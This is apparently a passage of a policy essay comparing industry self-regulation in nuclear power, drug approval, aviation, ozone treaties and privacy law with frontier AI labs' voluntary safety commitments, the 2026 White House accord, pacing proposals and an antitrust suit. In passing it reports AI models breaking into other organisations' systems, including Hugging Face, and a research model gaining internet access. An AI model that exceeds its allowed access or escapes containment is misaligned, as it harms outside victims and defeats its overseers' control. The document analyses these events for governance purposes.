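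The results look good. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, and plants' output rose from 56 per cent of capacity in 1980 to 88 per cent in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the institute as a surprising success. But the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and every operator joined the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Output also measures reliability better than safety. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid in one place. Both the institute's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors had missed it.

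People still disagree about whether such an institute could replace a regulator. Devanney considers the institute's inspectors far more competent than the NRC's. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, opposed letting plants' self-assessments replace the NRC's engineering inspections, because those inspections look for hidden faults that other checks can miss. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

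### What drug approval costs and saves

In the early 1960s, European mothers who had taken the drug thalidomide gave birth to babies with severe deformities. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept the drug off the American market under existing law, but Congress still tightened the rules. From 1962, a company had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and it could no longer start selling the drug simply because the FDA had missed a deadline.

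The average number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year fell from 41.5 in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, attributed the entire fall to the 1962 drug amendments. He used prescriptions and spending on doctors to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced under the old rules, and got about 41 a year. The law also kept out some useless drugs, but the share of new drugs that were useless hardly changed in his data. He put the net cost to patients at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines. That figure leaves out any harm the law prevented, because the article does not deal with drug safety.

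Peltzman's method credits the law with everything the prediction could not explain. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, pointed to other possible causes. Companies might have already made the easy discoveries, and thalidomide might have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious whatever the law required. They used Britain, where the rules stayed looser until 1971, as a comparison:

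| New drugs discovered per unit of research spending (1966–70 = 100) | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Research became less productive in both the United States and Britain, so the 1962 law cannot explain the whole decline. But by the late 1960s productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, and the British decline sped up after Britain tightened its own rules. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the 1962 law multiplied the cost of each new drug by 2.3. The law probably did reduce innovation, as Peltzman argued, but not by the amount he estimated.

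Later research weighed delay against the harm from unsafe drugs more directly. In 1992, Congress let drug companies pay fees to fund faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to medicines saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years.

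The harm from a single drug could outweigh the years of life saved by faster FDA reviews. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the painkiller Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States. If 44 per cent were fatal and each victim lost 16 years of life, even the lower figure implies a loss of about 620,000 years, twice the largest estimate of what faster reviews had saved. An FDA official objected that these deaths were estimated with a model rather than counted, and a slower review might have approved Vioxx too. Still, one rare mistake by an agency can cancel the benefits of years of good decisions.

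How cautious a regulator should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* examines the usual standard for clinical trials, which accepts a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will appear to work. The best threshold was 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and had no existing therapy in the analysis, and below 2.5 per cent for prostate cancer. A regulator that applies one level of caution to every product will therefore be too strict with some and too lax with others.

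### Delegated inspection and the Boeing 737 MAX

Air travel provides the strongest case for safety regulation. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, calculated that the risk of death per flight for airline passengers worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Governments contributed by certifying every new aircraft design, licensing pilots and investigating crashes, but better engines and navigation also helped.

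Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led new flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017.

The FAA let some Boeing employees check on the agency's behalf whether designs met federal rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this failed. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, could act on a reading from one sensor, and Boeing did not tell pilots about it. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the software, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response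 within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result, and the law did not require it to. In 2016, an employee who represented the FAA inside Boeing raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about the software activating repeatedly, but those concerns never reached the agency.

Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus was selling a new, more efficient rival aircraft. FAA managers had also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, and the committee's report calls the outcome regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote that report, but the Transportation Department's inspector general agreed with much of it. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification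 questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the auditors also found that the arrangement did not give Boeing's delegated staff enough independence from the company.

Others blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots. On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. This suggests that training could have prevented the crash, but the captain did not record using the switches in the maintenance log, so the crew who died the next day did not have that information.

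The FAA could not easily do all the checking itself, because many of the people who understand a new aircraft work for its manufacturer. In December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating checks to manufacturers' employees, but required the agency to approve each employee who acts on its behalf and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees' work.

### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

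Governments can free ride too, and no world government can tax those that do. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that protects people everywhere from ultraviolet light. The 1987 Montreal Protocol discouraged free riding by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join. In 1990, its members added a fund to help poorer members pay to phase out CFCs.

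Suppose each of ten similar countries can give up CFCs at a cost of 5, and doing so gives all ten countries a benefit of 1 each. If all ten act, each gains 5, but a country that acts alone loses 4. Now suppose members of a treaty to give up CFCs stop trading with non-members, and each lost trading partner costs a country 1.

| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining, no trade rule | Gain from joining, with trade rule |
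|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −13 |
| 4 | −4 | −5 |
| 7 | −4 | 1 |
| 9 | −4 | 5 |

The trade rule turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which every country wants to join once seven others have. Scott Barrett has explained the protocol's success in much this way. To avoid starting with too few members, the treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

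Payments bring in countries for which the trade rule isn't enough. If giving up CFCs costs one country 12, it loses 2 by joining even when the other nine are members. The nine would gain 18 between them from its cuts and the restored trade, so they can afford to pay it 3 to join.

Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Scientists advising the parties expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Cheating is hard to hide for long because scientists can detect CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018, researchers reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Others traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

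But ozone depletion may have been an easy problem. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country took part. The United States was therefore what Olson called a privileged member, one with enough to gain to act alone. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was also developing substitutes it could sell. Trade restrictions and payments mattered most for countries with less to gain, and they might not have been enough if substitutes had been scarce or expensive.

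### Privacy rules and small firms

A rule can also protect large companies by driving out small ones. Some of the best evidence comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared as a result of the law, and the number of new apps fell by half. The paper's model implies that consumers' gains from apps fall by about a third in the long run. This estimate leaves out what people gained in privacy, so it doesn't show whether the law was worth having.

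Much of the work of complying with a rule is the same for a firm of any size. If that work costs $100,000, it takes 10 per cent of the annual revenue of an app developer that earns $1 million, but only 0.001 per cent for a company that earns $10 billion. The same cost could shut out many of the small firms that build products on frontier models, but it would hardly affect who can build the models themselves, since a newcomer already needs billions of dollars for computing power. Applying rules only to the largest developers would avoid most of that damage, though it would miss a dangerous model from a smaller developer.

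### When self-regulation worked

Chemical companies and nuclear operators each had an industry-wide reputation to protect, so reputation alone cannot explain why one scheme did better. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who can judge a firm's conduct and have no stake in excusing it. In a later article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective programmes have a way to revise their rules.

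| | Nuclear operators | Chemical firms in the 1990s | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | A few dozen, all members | About 1,500, of which 160 or fewer were members | A handful |
| Competition for the same customers | Little | Strong | Strong |
| Who checked performance | Experts from other plants, and the NRC | The firms themselves | Mostly the labs themselves |
| What outsiders could measure | Shutdowns, equipment faults | Emissions from each plant | Some abilities, but not the risk of catastrophe |
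| Penalty for a poor record | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, closure by the NRC | Expulsion, never used | Lost customers and lawsuits |

Like the nuclear operators, the frontier AI labs are few enough that their chief executives could easily meet in one room. They also share a reputation, so an accident at one lab would hurt the others.

Rivalry is a bigger obstacle. Most nuclear operators in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories at prices that regulators set, so an engineer could help another company's plant without his own employer losing customers. AI labs sell similar products to the same customers. An inspector on loan from a rival would learn valuable secrets, so the labs would need inspectors who work for none of them.

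Rapid change and poor measurement make AI labs even harder to inspect. A reactor runs for decades with the same basic design, and inspectors can compare it with dozens of others. The 737 was a fifty-year-old design when the certification process failed to catch the danger of one new piece of software, and AI labs replace their models within months. King and Lenox needed ten years of emissions records to show that Responsible Care was not working. A comparable study of AI labs would cover many generations of models, and nobody can measure catastrophic risk as reliably as pounds of toxic waste.

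Most of these institutions also learned from disasters. Responsible Care followed Bhopal, the nuclear institute followed Three Mile Island, and Congress changed aircraft certification after 346 people died. Nobody could learn that way from a catastrophe that left no survivors. The record of drug regulation is also a reason for caution about strict rules, since people may die while they wait for a useful technology.

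The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for acting early, because governments agreed to it before most of the damage was done. They knew which chemicals to ban, and industry could replace those chemicals, but no country has a harmless substitute for the most capable AI. Trade restrictions might work on the chips used to train it, which customs officers can stop at a port as they could CFCs, but such restrictions cannot stop someone from sending a copy of a finished model over the internet.

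## AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

Like the chemical firms in Responsible Care, frontier labs have made public safety promises that carry no penalty if broken. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share what they learned about risks, guard their model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. The promises were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) points out that nobody created a way to monitor compliance.

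At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how dangerous a model may become before the company has to add stronger safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits that each company sets in its own framework.

Some labs already had such a framework. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar documents within months. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company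 has sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal group of safety leaders advises on whether it has done so, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice.

### How many promises the companies kept

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

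On average, the companies' own publications showed that they had met 53 per cent of the criteria. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13. Some promises did much better than others:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
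| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what people should not use it for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

This is roughly what one would expect of firms that supply safety when it is profitable. Every company reported what its models can do, which also advertises them. Catching an employee who plans to steal model weights protects the company, but much of the benefit goes to people a thief might harm. Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

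A company may guard its model weights well but say little about how, because a detailed description could help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop models at all, so the commitment did not suit them. A low score therefore means that a company published no proof of keeping its commitments, which does not establish that it broke them.

The scores also cannot show whether signing changed companies' practices. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to what the White House asked for.

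### The AI Safety Index

Because a company can keep all its promises and still do too little, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how good their safety practices are. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas.

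| Company | Overall grade | Change since winter 2025 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | None | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | Down | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | None | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | Up | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | Down | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | None | D− | F |
| xAI | F | Down | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | Down | F | F |
| Mistral | F | New | F | F |

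"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. It was the weakest area across the industry.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, which depend on how much safety the reviewers think the world needs. One of the 37 headings is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, which a careful lab could reasonably decline to do. Reviewers also decided for themselves how much each heading should count. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, and it could not assess how much they spend on protecting their model weights.

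The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

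In the same update, OpenAI promised new reports on how well its safeguards work, but it weakened other commitments by moving the danger of AI persuading or manipulating people out of the framework and into its ordinary usage policies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised in February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Its promises to delay depend on competitors and cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

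| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every rival | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals at the frontier have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
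| A close rival is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The second and fourth rows fit an assurance game, in which a lab takes care only if the others do. Race models predict this too, because a lab that slows down alone gives up its position while its rivals continue to create most of the danger.

But a lab that never intended to pause might write the same clause as an excuse. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead is some evidence against this, since a lab that wanted only an excuse would not need to make that promise. The evidence is limited because Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead.

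To keep a conditional promise, even a sincere lab must know what its rivals are doing. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation applies. This is the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

OpenAI's clause could also allow several small relaxations to add up to a large one. In the earlier example of a rogue release, five careful labs and one reckless one created a total risk of about 24 per cent. If one careful lab lets its risk rise from 1 to 5 per cent, the total rises to 27 per cent, an increase the lab might not consider meaningful. If all five do the same, the total rises to 38 per cent.

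The clause makes more sense for misuse than for accidents. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, a lab protects few people by refusing. But a lab's own accidents are no less harmful when its rivals are careless. OpenAI's escaped models would have harmed Hugging Face just as much if every other lab had been reckless too.

### Why Anthropic says it changed its policy

Anthropic argues in the introduction to its policy that a careful lab that paused while others continued could leave the world less safe, because the least careful labs would then set the pace. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that this situation has not yet arisen.

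In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added that the danger limits were hard to apply. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests do not show that the risk is high either, and stronger models are available before longer laboratory studies finish. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

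Finally, one company may be unable to provide some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the future safeguards loosely, but said that doing so would have defeated the promise's purpose.

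The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up hard commitments and would now release a model whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still preferred that Anthropic abandon its commitments openly rather than break them silently.

Anthropic has also strengthened parts of its policy. It now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and in some circumstances outside experts must review these reports and publish their findings. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. About once a year, an outside party will check whether the company followed its procedures. These changes make Anthropic's decisions easier for outsiders to judge, but they don't oblige the company to stop.

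In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard shortly before activating it that same month. It removed all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question did not depend much on a few employees who might steal a model. That may be right, but a company that writes its own rules can change them just before they become expensive to follow.

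### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign this accord.

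Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four layers of control and audit that each company agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
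3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by giving specific people the job of checking. But it sets no penalties, names no auditors and doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. The auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditors' findings. Each company can also choose its own auditor, so labs could look for a lenient one. They could do the same under Ball's plan for private certifiers, but that plan has a commission that could revoke a certifier's licence, and the accord does not.

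At first the accord had no deadlines either. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies have now agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board review by the same date. There is still no deadline for the auditors to finish.

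Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Zuckerberg described it as a start, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) judged the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered.

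Critics doubted that self-policing was enough. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised them before. They quoted Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who said that only liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of the labs' decisions. The accord itself says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

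### When companies have held back

The labs have also done things a purely selfish firm would be expected to avoid. The best evidence that a voluntary promise changed a lab's behaviour is that Anthropic built filters to meet the standard in its original policy. The filters block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic says some other companies have since adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute also credits Anthropic's research on whether models scheme against their developers, OpenAI's use of outside testers, and Meta's rewards for people who report flaws related to catastrophic risks.

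Labs have held back products too. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in software, including virtually every major operating system and browser, and could write programs to exploit them. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. Both decisions probably cost the companies sales. But releasing a model that then helped criminals break into millions of computers could have cost them far more, so the danger may have been obvious enough for the companies to hold back out of self-interest.

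Incident reports are harder to explain by self-interest. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. But OpenAI disclosed its incident after the victim did. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach.

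### What the companies would have done otherwise

None of this shows how labs behave without government pressure, because they have seldom been free of it. California, New York and the European Union have all written rules for frontier developers, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets such requirements. Federal testing before release is officially voluntary, but labs may have little choice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of licensing. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had decided not to publish its testing framework, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the testing is voluntary in practice.

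A lab that expects regulation may behave well to prevent or influence it, in which case the record makes self-regulation look better than it is. The record could also make self-regulation look worse than it is, because labs might have broken a badly designed law as often as they abandoned their own promises. A binding rule written in 2023 might also have fixed in place the danger limits that Anthropic later found unworkable.

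Some voluntary promises have since become legal duties, which allows a rough comparison with those that have not. As deadlines under American and European rules approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks, as the new rules require. Four of the five also weakened their pledges to pause, which were still voluntary. This suggests that the law made a difference, but the comparison is far from a controlled experiment. Publishing a document costs much less than pausing, so the companies might have made the same choices without any law. And in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral, a French company, to publish a full framework.

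## The 2026 attempt to agree on slowing down

Labs usually make safety promises individually. In the second half of 2026, the leading labs considered slowing down together. The race models suggest this would do far more good than individual promises, but US antitrust law may prohibit it.

### From the employees' letter to an outline for a law

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In all, 1,224 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter also described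 "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down now. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development by helping to build the next generation of models, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that more capable models with similar faults might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of alignment research could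 greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

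Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

President Trump refused two days later. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. China's state media were also hostile. China Daily, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, compared the plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Amodei had presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up America's lead, so Chinese labs had little reason to welcome it. The White House accord at the end of September covered audits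 but not the speed of AI development.

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had become more likely because Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress. Amodei rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. The table draws on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a detailed summary in Japanese.

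| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic already does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before release, and also when training or internal use begins | Publishes regular risk reports |
| Testing and audits | Tests by an agency or a licensed third party, with power to block release, training or internal use | Has outsiders review some of its reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's | Has begun working with them |
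| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve the next one | Is trying a wait of 14 days |
| Safety that matches capability | Power to stop training or deployment if safeguards fall short | Has delayed its next large training run |

States could still pass stricter rules in many areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm its carelessness caused.

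OpenAI published a proposal for shared safety standards on the same day. Others thought such plans were too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### Pauses and releases

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that after the Hugging Face breach OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and suspended work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had come at "real competitive cost".

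Anthropic delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

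Six weeks is about a ninth of the 12 months that the more modest common rule in Gan's model could add. The real slowdown may be even smaller, because Anthropic's small-scale research continues in the meantime and could help the company make up some of the time later.

Companies also kept releasing new models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, three weeks before announcing its delay. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both defended such releases by saying they meant to slow down, not stop.

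By the end of November, the labs had announced no common limit on speed. Each had decided for itself what to delay and for how long.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. If every baker in a town agrees to bake fewer loaves, bread becomes scarcer and more expensive. Holland & Knight explain that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a similar restriction on output or innovation. If an improvement due in January arrives in July, someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot gets less for their money. A lab that decides to wait without consulting its rivals avoids this problem because it has made no agreement.

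Such an agreement can be illegal even if the companies making it have good intentions. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court held that anyone who thinks competition is bad for an industry should ask Congress for an exemption.

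Amodei asked the government for help, writing that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

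Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was hostile to the idea. On 15 September he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He later said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established firms from new competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that a month before the essay, he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and healthy.

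Other officials said genuine safety work needs no exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offering to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, agreed that his company needed no waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, and said the three companies had been doing so for several weeks.

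The two sides were partly talking about different things. Under a 2014 policy statement, companies can generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as how to recognise one, so a lab can probably warn its rivals about a flaw that let its models escape. But the statement does not settle whether labs may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which was the second of Amodei's three steps. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such an agreement needed special protection.

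Before anyone had resolved this, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs accept that AI may need to slow down for safety, but object to rivals arranging this among themselves.

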